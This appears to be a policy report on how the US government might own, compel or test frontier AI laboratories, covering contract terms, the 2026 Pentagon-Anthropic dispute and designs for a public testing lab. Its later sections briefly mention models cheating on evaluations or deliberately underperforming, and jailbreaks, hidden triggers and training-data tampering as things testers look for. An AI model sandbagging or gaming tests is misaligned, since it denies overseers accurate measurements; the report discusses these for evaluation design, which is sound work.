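| Term | Sample clause | Company's likely objection | Government's likely objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights and discoveries | The government owns all weights and gets a permanent right to use the company's code there. The company may reuse unclassified methods six months before its rivals receive them. | A later operator could learn its best methods. | Public money would improve one company's products. |
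| Fee | A fixed yearly sum, with no share of revenue and no bonus for speed | The fee would not make up for losing good researchers. | Officials could not reward excellent work. |
| Staff | A permanent core works for a subsidiary. Others come on full-time loan for at least two years. | Two years is several generations of models. | People would leave just as they became useful. |
| Separation | The subsidiary has its own board, offices and network, and does no work on rivals' models. | It would have to pay for everything twice. | Nobody can police private conversations. |
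| Indemnity | The government bears outside losses, unless managers knowingly broke agreed safety rules. | A court might treat an honest mistake as deliberate. | Taxpayers would pay for ordinary carelessness. |
| Halting work | Either side may stop a training run, but only the government may restart it. The company may decline a task but not stop others from doing it. | The government could give its methods to someone less careful. | The operator could delay urgent work. |
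| Exit | The company gives a year's notice. The government may remove named managers at once. | Officials could remove managers for political reasons. | A year is too short to find a successor. |

The government could insist on DuPont's terms and own all the weights and discoveries, or it could let the company own them and take a licence for itself. The six-month head start is a compromise. An AI company would probably expect some commercial benefit, as General Electric did when it took over Hanford. Six months is a long time in AI, so the company would value the head start highly and its rivals would protest. The government could shorten it for a company that also received a large fee.

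The government could pay no fee (as at Sandia), a fixed fee, or a performance fee. Charging no fee would look good in public but would hide whatever else the company hoped to gain. A performance fee would be too small to influence a company as large as Anthropic. The operator of Los Alamos could earn at most $63.4 million in 2014, an amount Anthropic spent about every eight hours in the third quarter of 2026. A modest fixed fee would at least be easy to understand.

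The company could lend staff to the laboratory and keep paying their salaries, as DuPont did, or move them to a new payroll, as happened at Sandia. Loans attract people who want to return to the company, but they may still own its shares. Transferred staff could sell their shares and stay when the operator changed, so the laboratory's managers and security staff should transfer. Researchers on loan could spend their first six months back at the company on unrelated work. But California does not generally enforce agreements that stop people from joining a competitor, so someone who resigned could go straight to a rival, and the laboratory could then rely only on secrecy rules.

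A company could separate the unit that runs the laboratory through internal barriers, a subsidiary or a complete sale. AT&T used a subsidiary, which would probably be enough for a laboratory with no role in evaluating the company's rivals. A complete sale would protect the government better, but the unit would soon lose the connection to frontier work that made the company attractive as an operator.

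DuPont's indemnity covered even its own mistakes, because nobody could insure a plutonium plant. An AI operator would ask for the same protection, since a model that broke into other organisations' computers could cause losses that no insurer had priced. The exception for knowingly breaking safety rules would give managers a reason to care about harm to outsiders, which the arrangements for Hanford's waste did not. Managers could protect themselves by reporting problems early.

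The clause on halting work covers disagreements about purpose as well as danger. The University of California wanted no say over weapons policy, but some AI companies want limits on how governments use their models. A right to decline would let the company keep its own people out of a project. The government could then assign the project to other staff, and both sides should know this before signing.

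Long notice periods do not guarantee a smooth exit. DuPont left Hanford about a year after the war, while the University of California stayed at Los Alamos for decades despite a 90-day clause. The outcomes differed partly because the Army found General Electric to replace DuPont. The sponsor of an AI laboratory should therefore keep a possible successor informed from the first year, even if it never needs one.

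### Agreement, purchase or compulsion

A voluntary contract would be the simplest way to bring in a company, but the government would have to offer more than money. Electricity, building sites, secure facilities and secret warnings about hackers would be more tempting. Presidential requests persuaded AT&T and DuPont, but they might work less well on a company that had seen how the government treated Anthropic.

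Officials have discussed another kind of agreement, in which companies give the government shares. *US government could take stakes in major AI companies* (Deutscher, 2026) describes a plan under which OpenAI would donate equity to a fund for American households. Such a fund would receive a share of the companies' profits, but a small shareholding would not give the government a laboratory or the right to decide what anyone works on.

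The government could also buy a company that had run out of money, as Schneier and Sanders propose. It would get the weights, code and records, but creditors would want payment, and Google or Microsoft might outbid it. Many of the chips the company used would belong to cloud providers. Researchers could leave within days of hearing about the failure, so the government would need to make job offers before completing the purchase.

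To compel a company, the government would probably rely on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that lets the president direct private industry for national defence. Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic*, explains that the strength of the government's legal position depends on what it demands. It could clearly require a company to serve it before other customers. It might be able to demand an existing model without the company's contractual limits on use, since the law gives the president broad power to set conditions when allocating services. Forcing a company to retrain a model would be harder to defend, because a retrained model looks like a new product and the company could argue that the order violated its freedom of speech.

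An order under the Defense Production Act to run a government laboratory looks more like an order to retrain a model than an order to serve one customer first. No AI company sells this service, and the regulations let a company refuse an order for a service it does not perform, unless the Commerce Department directs otherwise. A company that simply refused would risk criminal penalties, so it would probably comply under protest and ask a court to intervene. As of February 2026, the Act's last extension ran only through September, so later orders would depend on Congress renewing it.

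### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The government threatened to use this law in February 2026. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model, Claude, since 2024, and in July 2025 the Defense Department signed a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. That autumn the department asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous warfare, and that existing law did not account for what AI could do in mass surveillance.

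On 24 February Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. Otherwise, he would declare it a supply chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that might sabotage military systems, or he might use the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without the restrictions. It was hard to reconcile labeling Anthropic dangerous with treating it as indispensable. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) later treated this conflict as evidence that the government did not really fear sabotage.

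On 27 February President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Defense Secretary Hegseth barred military contractors from any commercial activity with the company. NNSA told its teams to pause work that used Anthropic's models. If Anthropic had been operating one of NNSA's laboratories, a dispute over a different contract could have stopped work at the whole site. An operating contract would need a clause to keep the laboratory open during such a dispute.

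Talks continued anyway. On 4 March, a day after Hegseth formally signed the designation, his chief negotiator wrote to Anthropic that "we are very close here". In April the company discussed Mythos, its new model capable of hacking, with White House officials. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* reports that Trump said after a G7 meeting that Anthropic was no longer a national security threat.

The courts disagreed. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin in California ruled that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its public criticism, and that Hegseth had no power to order contractors to boycott the company. She left the Defense Department free to choose another supplier and to end its contracts with Anthropic lawfully. But the department had also used a second law, and Anthropic challenged that use in Washington, where an appeals court upheld the company's designation as a supply chain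 risk by two votes to one on 25 September. The majority thought the department had reasonably feared that Anthropic might design Claude to refuse military tasks (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*).

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* lists it as still open in November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to agree because it has overturned similar rulings three times since 2018. Meanwhile, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its work.

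Neither ruling decided whether the government could compel a company to supply a model, because Hegseth never carried out that threat. The rulings dealt with excluding a company, which is much easier than forcing it to work for the government. The $200 million agreement was worth about a day of Anthropic's spending at its later rate. The wider measures were far more dangerous to the company, which gave evidence that they would cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. If the California ruling stands, the government will have lost much of the power those measures gave it to frighten companies into an agreement.

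### Whether coercion would scatter the staff

*Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, by a former technical employee of a frontier AI company writing as jhallard, argues that coercion would destroy what the government wanted to control. In its scenario, after the government forces a company to retrain a model, employees stop working late and start protecting themselves with paperwork. A few senior researchers resign, probably beginning with AI safety specialists. Managers spend months reorganising, investors become nervous, and customers leave as the models fall behind. The government rescues the company in exchange for board seats, but by then the best models come from elsewhere.

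Some history supports this. Groves gave up his plan to put the Los Alamos physicists in uniform after some of the scientists Oppenheimer wanted to recruit objected, and Robert Bacher joined with a resignation ready in case the laboratory became military. More recently, Meta paid enormous sums for researchers from other companies and, in jhallard's view, still did not rejoin the leading AI companies. Teams seem to have know-how that individual members do not take with them when they leave.

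The government's pressure on Anthropic in 2026 is at most weak evidence against the argument. Anthropic kept releasing strong models and its value rose, but it resisted the government's demands, which may have made its employees more loyal, and a court order blocked the harshest measures for most of the period. Nobody has yet seen how researchers behave after their company gives in and retrains a model against their wishes.

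Departures would also depend on where else researchers could work. If the government coerced one company, its researchers could join another. If it put every American company under similar rules, researchers would have to stay, move abroad or leave the field. At Los Alamos, where weapons physicists had few other employers, nearly all the staff stayed when the operator changed. A takeover of the whole industry might therefore cause fewer departures than the coercion of a single company, though it would do more damage to competition.

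Jhallard also gives the best reason to think the argument will weaken. Companies are trying to automate their research, and a company that depended on 15 executives and many AI systems would be easier to control than one that depended on 200 researchers. A government could wait for that to happen, but there would then be fewer people who might object to a dangerous order or notice a strange result.

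The argument is convincing if a company must keep improving its models against the wishes of its staff, but much weaker if the government only wants to keep using a model it already has. Deployed copies of Claude do not change by themselves, and the California court found that Anthropic could not alter them or shut them down. The government could keep using one after every researcher had left, until newer models made it obsolete.

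### What the White House already controls

By the summer of 2026 the White House had considerable influence over who could use new models, though it owned none of them. An executive order in June set up a voluntary process for officials to examine the most advanced models for up to 30 days before release. It also asked companies to work with the government to choose "trusted partners" for early access, according to *Trump's AI E-(I)-O could let feds pick winners and losers*.

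The arrangement soon seemed less voluntary. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that on 12 June officials gave Anthropic 90 minutes to withdraw its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. They cited a security concern but did not explain it, and the Commerce Department's own tests of Fable had found nothing serious. Later that afternoon the government imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from using the models, and Anthropic took them offline for everyone.

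Two weeks later, OpenAI limited its new model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to customers the administration had approved. The company said this should not become "the long-term default" (O'Brien, *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*, 2026). Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had wanted every relevant part of the government to test and approve the model first, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). The government lifted the export controls on Anthropic's models on 30 June, but Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026) notes that the Commerce Department kept the power to restrict access again.

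In July the White House went further and began deciding which organisations could use the newest models, according to CNBC's *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026). Anthropic and OpenAI had previously chosen the members of their own early-access groups. Quartz (2026) reports that a new programme, Gold Eagle, would require companies to get the government's agreement before including a partner in a launch. A White House official denied that the government approved private releases, and the administration called participation voluntary.

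Both descriptions may be accurate. A company can legally refuse a voluntary request and still expect trouble for refusing, especially after seeing Anthropic's models disappear in an afternoon. The rules were also unclear. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House’s AI Whitelist* reports uncertainty outside the administration about the trusted partner list. *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026) reports that in August lawmakers attacked the government's "ad-hoc" approach.

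### What ownership would add

The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* argues that authority over the release of models now matters more than ownership. It expects the leading AI companies to become something like defence contractors, with private owners, secret government work and official priority in a crisis. The events of 2026 largely support this argument. The government delayed two companies' models without buying shares in either, and owning a laboratory would not have given it more power over those companies.

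A government that owned a laboratory could have it train the models the government wanted, spend more computing time on safety and continue research that has no commercial value. The power to block a release does not let a government make a company do any of these things. Ownership would also let the government know more about a model's training than a company chooses to disclose, and spare it from negotiating over permitted uses every time it wanted a new version.

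Those benefits depend heavily on the operator. If an AI company ran the laboratory with its own code and borrowed staff, the government would own the weights but would still need the company to make the next model. The Defense Department already had copies of Claude that Anthropic could not switch off, and its dispute with Anthropic was about the contract. A laboratory would put the government in a better position only if it obtained the code, kept enough of the staff and could find another operator.

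## Setting up a public laboratory to test AI models

A government can assess how dangerous companies' models are without training its own. It needs skilled testers, secure computers and early access to the models. In late 2026 the US government had some of each, spread across several bodies, but none of those bodies had a standing legal right to examine a model before its release.

### Who tests models now

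The main federal tester of AI models is a small office in the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department. It opened under President Biden as the AI Safety Institute and became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025. By October 2026 it had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), because President Trump prefers to call AI "super intelligence". The main plans to enlarge the office use the older name, CAISI.

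Companies let CAISI test their models under voluntary agreements. OpenAI and Anthropic signed the first ones in 2024, and Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed new ones in May 2026. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Companies often weaken or remove a model's safeguards for these tests so CAISI can measure what the model can do as well as how often it refuses. The agreements also allow testing in classified facilities, and experts from other agencies can take part.

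CAISI's job is to lead unclassified tests of AI models for demonstrable dangers, such as help with hacking or with biological and chemical weapons. But its mandate, as set out in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, also includes guarding American companies against burdensome foreign regulation and helping to ensure American dominance of international standards. An office with both jobs might hesitate to publish bad results for an American model.

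The office also has little money and unstable leadership. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report, puts its budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart gets. In April 2026 the government hired a director and fired him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has been filling in. In August members of Congress began asking why CAISI had stopped publishing its safety reports on particular models. Two former officials said the White House had recently asked CAISI's staff to report to it informally. Critics fear this will soften the findings, while others hope it will bring the office more money and attention.

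CAISI still publishes some work. NIST is taking comments until 22 February 2027 on its draft guidance for measuring "uplift", meaning how much a model adds to what a person could do without it. The guidance could help other testers, but the public cannot learn from it whether a particular model is dangerous.

Some of the testing work goes to private partners. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) reports that in October 2026 the data company Scale AI published DualChem, a set of tests for chemistry risks that it made through a partnership with CAISI. Meta, which makes AI models, bought 49 percent of Scale in 2025. That does not mean the tests favour Meta, but it creates a potential conflict of interest like the one the Air Force faced with Ramo-Wooldridge.

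A separate process covers hacking ability. The June 2026 executive order on early access, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), told officials to develop secret tests of models' hacking skills. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects military networks, decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". The order rules out using this process to create compulsory licences. The White House finished the detailed framework in August but had not published it by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

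Nuclear weapons are the clearest case for government testers, because only people with clearances know which answers would help a bomb-maker. Anthropic began letting NNSA test its models in 2024. The following year, Anthropic and NNSA announced a filter, developed with the national laboratories, that distinguished worrying conversations about nuclear technology from harmless ones with 96 percent accuracy in early trials. This work depends on good relations between the company and the government. NNSA paused its teams' use of Anthropic's models in February 2026 during a dispute over military contracts, and that dispute could have interrupted safety testing too.

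MITRE and RAND do related work, but neither tests new models in general. MITRE is setting up AI centers with NIST that focus on manufacturing and on protecting critical infrastructure. The centers will draw on MITRE's AI laboratory and on ATLAS, its public catalogue of attacks on AI systems. RAND has studied whether chatbots help people plan biological attacks. In a 2024 experiment, it found no significant difference between plans teams made with chatbots and plans made without them, but those chatbots were far weaker than today's.

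Britain's AI Security Institute, which tests AI models, is part of the civil service. It gets about $80 million a year, eight times CAISI's budget, and by 2025 it had more than 100 technical staff. It too relies on companies' consent. Its example weakens the argument that only a contractor can hire good testers, although Britain had to pay some of them much more than ordinary civil servants.

### How to found an FFRDC

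A contractor-run testing laboratory would first need a federal agency as its sponsor. The Defense Department would be a difficult choice because Congress has barred it every year since 1993 from creating new FFRDCs. The Commerce Department is a more natural choice because it already houses CAISI.

Commerce would then have to show that nobody else can meet the need. The Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group that wants such a laboratory, argues that existing centers do other work. The Software Engineering Institute, which Carnegie Mellon University runs, works on AI for defence. The National Cybersecurity FFRDC, which MITRE runs for NIST, deals with computer security, and Los Alamos mostly uses AI for science. Commerce would have more trouble ruling out commercial testing firms, since more of them are entering the business. It could argue that a firm hoping for repeat work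 from an AI company is a poor substitute for a public tester.

The sponsoring agency next needs legal authority and money. In 2002, Congress explicitly authorized the Department of Homeland Security to create FFRDCs. An agency can also create one under the general purchasing rules, but it must be able to promise reasonably steady funding. For Commerce, that probably means persuading the appropriations committees, because CAISI's whole budget would not pay for even the pilot version of the proposed laboratory.

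Once it has a plan, the agency must publish at least three notices over 90 days, describing the proposed center and asking for comments. The White House's procurement policy office reviews the plan. The agency then invites bids, chooses an operator and signs a sponsoring agreement. AI companies and organizations in which they own large stakes should not be allowed to bid for a testing laboratory.

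Throughout this process, the agency needs enough experts of its own to judge the center's work. The Federation would give that job to CAISI, which might struggle to do it with a small budget and no permanent director. Founding the laboratory would therefore be a reason to spend more on CAISI, although Congress might see it as grounds for cutting CAISI's budget.

NIST took 17 months to award the contract for the National Cybersecurity FFRDC, from its first notice on 22 April 2013 to its selection of MITRE on 24 September 2014. The Department of Homeland Security took a similar time to create a systems engineering center that it announced in April 2008. If the Department of Commerce published its first notice in January 2027 and moved at the same pace, it would choose an operator in about June 2028. The operator would still have to hire staff and get computers running.

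The notices can take as little as 90 days, so an agency could save time by drafting the contract and holding the competition more quickly. It could also give the first tasks to the cybersecurity center, if that center's contract covered them. The Aerospace Corporation grew much faster in 1960 because most of its early staff came from an existing organisation, and a new tester could also grow faster if it took over a working team.

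### The proposed National AI Laboratory

The Federation proposes that the Department of Commerce establish a National AI Laboratory within two years. Much of the laboratory's work would be on measurement, because a model can currently do well on a test but badly at the job the test is supposed to represent. The laboratory would look for tests that predict performance on real tasks, then help turn them into national and international standards.

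The laboratory would also look for security weaknesses in American and foreign models. These include prompts that get around a model's refusals, hidden behaviour triggered by a particular input, and tampering with training data. Staff would test new models regularly, and some would be ready to respond to urgent problems. Others would do longer-term research on how models work, partly because such work would attract good researchers.

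The Federation describes two possible sizes:

- A pilot would have dozens of researchers and support staff and cost a few tens of millions of dollars a year, about as much as the cybersecurity center. It could not cover every task but could start sooner.
- The full laboratory would be closer to the Software Engineering Institute, with its staff of about 700 and budget of about $130 million.

The larger budget is 13 times CAISI's and more than one and a half times the British institute's. But it would pay for a much smaller staff if the laboratory matched AI companies' pay.

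The Federation expects computing to cost millions of dollars a year, depending on the laboratory's size. That estimate was reasonable for tests in which a model answers a list of questions, but it looks low for tests in which a model works on a task for hours, since testers have to repeat each task many times to learn how often something goes wrong.

The proposal has two larger weaknesses. It gives the laboratory no right to see unreleased models, so staff would have to rely on CAISI's voluntary agreements or wait for the public version. It also makes supporting American AI exports part of the laboratory's job. Reliable tests might well help exports, but this role would put the laboratory under pressure when it found a fault in a product American companies were selling abroad. Another part of the Commerce Department could promote exports instead.

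Starting with the pilot makes sense. If companies refused to give a few dozen testers proper access, hiring 700 would not help.

### Four other ways to do it

The quickest change would be to enlarge CAISI. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security*, a separate proposal from about mid-2025, proposes $155 million to $275 million to set up a stronger office and $67 million to $155 million a year to run it. The office would have 80 to 150 technical staff, and its director could take urgent warnings straight to the president.

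Much of the difficulty is in providing secure computers. Some tests need a copy of the model weights, and a tester holding weights from several companies would be an attractive target for foreign spies. The proposal therefore includes a small computing center with no outside connection, built to the highest of the five security levels in RAND's scheme. It might need only 128 to 512 advanced chips, compared with the 16,000 that Meta used to train one of its large models in 2024. Less sensitive tests could run on the Energy Department's machines. Without the secure center, CAISI would have to test the most dangerous models on their makers' computers or not test them at all.

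A larger CAISI would still be exposed to politics. In June 2026 the House Science Committee approved a bill by Representative Jay Obernolte to write the office into law (Roll Call, *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science*, 2026). By mid-September none of the 11 AI bills that House committees had approved that summer had reached the floor (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). A law could keep the office open and make its funding more secure, but it would not by itself stop the government from firing a director or holding back a report.

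The government could also use existing FFRDCs. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) points out that the NSA both sets the secret standard for hacking ability and decides which models meet it, so nobody outside the agency can catch its mistakes. The paper suggests that Defense Department centers such as Lincoln Laboratory do independent assessments, while officials keep the final decision. These centers already have contracts, cleared staff and secure buildings.

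This would save the 17 months, but the Federation is too confident about the centers' spare capacity, given that Congress limits their staff time. As the Federation says, the centers do not depend on AI companies for money, but they do depend on the Defense Department, which buys AI models. The NSA itself sponsors one of the centers the Federation recommends, the Institute for Defense Analyses' Center for Communications and Computing, so that center would be a poor choice to check the NSA's judgment.

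The White House is trying private auditors first. On 29 September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes the accord's commitments as voluntary. They cover internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). The White House later gave companies until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors. As of early November, the administration had not explained how it would check that companies kept their promises.

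Auditors can start quickly because they need only a contract with the company, and several firms can work at once. But the company chooses and pays the auditor and can limit what the auditor sees. Financial auditing has the same problem. After the energy company Enron collapsed, Congress created a board in 2002 to inspect the auditors of public companies. A similar system for AI would need a public body to write the standards, approve the auditors and preferably assign them to companies.

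Many advocacy groups want to go further. In a September 2026 letter to Senate leaders, published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), they asked for compulsory independent audits and for safety standards set by the government instead of the companies. One House measure would also require outside audits, along with incident reports.

The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from two Democrats and a Republican in the House, would place government evaluators inside AI companies. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares it with two other proposals. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require government approval before a company releases an advanced model, and Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive of the three. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could have models tested and block dangerous ones.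 None had become law by early December.

Evaluators inside a company could see a model during training and watch how employees use it before release. This matters because some of the worst incidents of 2026 involved models that were not for sale. Nuclear power plants already have resident federal inspectors. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission moves them after at most seven years so they do not become too attached to one plant. At an AI company, where methods and staff change faster, two years would be a better limit.

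| Design | Speed | Access to models | Independence | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| National AI Laboratory | About 17 months to choose an operator, then hiring | Whatever companies allow | No stake in the models, but one agency provides its money | None of its own |
| Larger CAISI | Can begin now, but secure computers would take over a year | Existing agreements, including some unreleased models | Officials can fire the director or withhold reports | None without a new law |
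| Existing FFRDCs | Can begin once a sponsor approves the work | Through the agencies they advise | Free of AI companies, but close to the military | Advice only |
| Private auditors | White House deadline of 31 December 2026 | Whatever the contract allows | The company usually chooses and pays | None unless Congress requires audits |
| Evaluators inside companies | Most of the draft's measures would start 18 months after it became law | Could include training and internal use | Government employees, but in daily contact with the company | Strong, if Congress passes the bill |

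These designs would work better in combination, because effective testing needs both the power to demand a model and staff able to test it. If Congress passed one of the three bills, the regulator could sponsor an FFRDC for the difficult tests and leave routine checks to auditors. Until then, more money for CAISI would probably achieve the most, because it already has the agreements.

### Rules to keep the tester independent

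The testing laboratory should rely on multi-year funding from Congress and refuse gifts from AI companies and from people or foundations with large investments in those companies.

Gifts from foundations need attention too, as RAND's experience shows. Politico reported in 2023 that RAND had received more than $15 million that year from Open Philanthropy, a funder of work on AI risk and biosecurity. It also reported that RAND staff had helped draft President Biden's executive order on AI. Open Philanthropy's main donor, Dustin Moskovitz, had invested in Anthropic. Critics thought the money had given one view of AI risk too much influence. Members of the House Science Committee also questioned NIST's plans to fund research at RAND for the new AI Safety Institute.

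RAND replied that its purpose was to advise policymakers and that its review procedures protected its research from funders. Outsiders could not tell whether RAND would have chosen the same subjects without Open Philanthropy's grants, although nobody showed that the foundation had dictated a result, and a foundation that worries about AI will naturally pay for research on its dangers. RAND's president, Jason Matheny, had also been a trustee of a body that helps choose Anthropic's board. He stepped down in December 2023 to avoid possible conflicts with RAND's policy work, which was sensible, though he could have done so earlier. The rules for FFRDCs would not have prevented grants to the rest of RAND, so the contract for a testing laboratory should also cover its parent organisation.

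Companies often let researchers use their models free of charge. Free access can influence researchers as funding does, so the laboratory should pay the normal price. It should also run its most sensitive tests on its own machines, because a company that hosts a test can see the questions and might train its next model on them.

The ban on owning shares in AI companies should cover trustees, temporary consultants and close family as well as testers. It should also apply to shares in large cloud companies and chipmakers, whose profits depend heavily on AI, though ordinary index funds could be exempt. An organisation that writes tests for the laboratory should disclose its owners. Scale, which Meta partly owns, could still contribute a chemistry test, but staff with no connection to Meta would have to check it before anyone used it to compare models.

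Testers' later employment is harder to control. A tester who hopes for a job at Anthropic may go easy on its models without meaning to, but a long ban on joining AI companies would discourage good people from becoming testers. A tester who starts discussing a job with a company should immediately stop testing its models and those of its rivals. The laboratory could also require departing researchers to give six months' notice, during which they would receive full pay but stay away from current tests. At the 2026 limit on reimbursable pay, that would cost about $350,000 per researcher, a reasonable price for keeping recent knowledge of the tests away from the companies.

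The laboratory also needs protection from its sponsor. It should publish a summary of every evaluation within, say, 60 days of a model's release. Officials could remove details that would help an attacker but not change the conclusion, and they should have to tell Congress whenever they delay a report. A rule like this would have made it much harder for CAISI to stay silent in 2026 without an explanation.

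### How to tell if the tester is failing

A laboratory can run many tests and still miss the dangers that matter. Before each model's public release, the laboratory's staff should record what they expect it to be able to do. Six months after release, they should compare this record with what users and attackers have managed to do with the model. One missed ability may be bad luck, but several of the same kind would mean the tests were wrong.

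Accident reports would help with this comparison. The Super Intelligence Force, a White House AI task force that began work in October 2026, has told companies to report accidents, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). The laboratory should see all of these reports, including those about models that companies use only internally.

Britain's institute could independently test some of the same models as the laboratory. If their results differed, each team could check its own work for mistakes. Agreement would be reassuring only if the teams had used different methods, since teams using the same methods would probably miss the same things.

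Scores can also be wrong because a model has cheated, a problem NIST has published research on in tests of AI agents. A model may seem more skilled than it is if it finds the answers online, or safer than it is if it deliberately underperforms. Testers have to read a sample of what the model did to catch this, and a laboratory that publishes only scores is probably not reading enough.

Worsening access is an early warning of less useful testing, so the laboratory should record how many days it had with each model, whether it could remove the safeguards, and whether the company changed the model afterwards. If a company used to provide the weights a month before release and now offers three days with the finished product, even good testers will produce worse tests.

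Whether anyone acts on the results also matters. When NIST announced that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, it did not say how many had led a company to delay a model or fix a fault. If a laboratory's findings never change a decision, the models it tests may all be safe, but more likely its tests are too easy or companies ignore it. It would also be suspicious if bad results went mainly to companies that had quarrelled with the White House.

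The plan for a larger CAISI includes a GAO review after three years. That is too late for a laboratory whose first tests could be obsolete within a year, so outside experts with the right clearances should check its predictions, access and unpublished reports annually.
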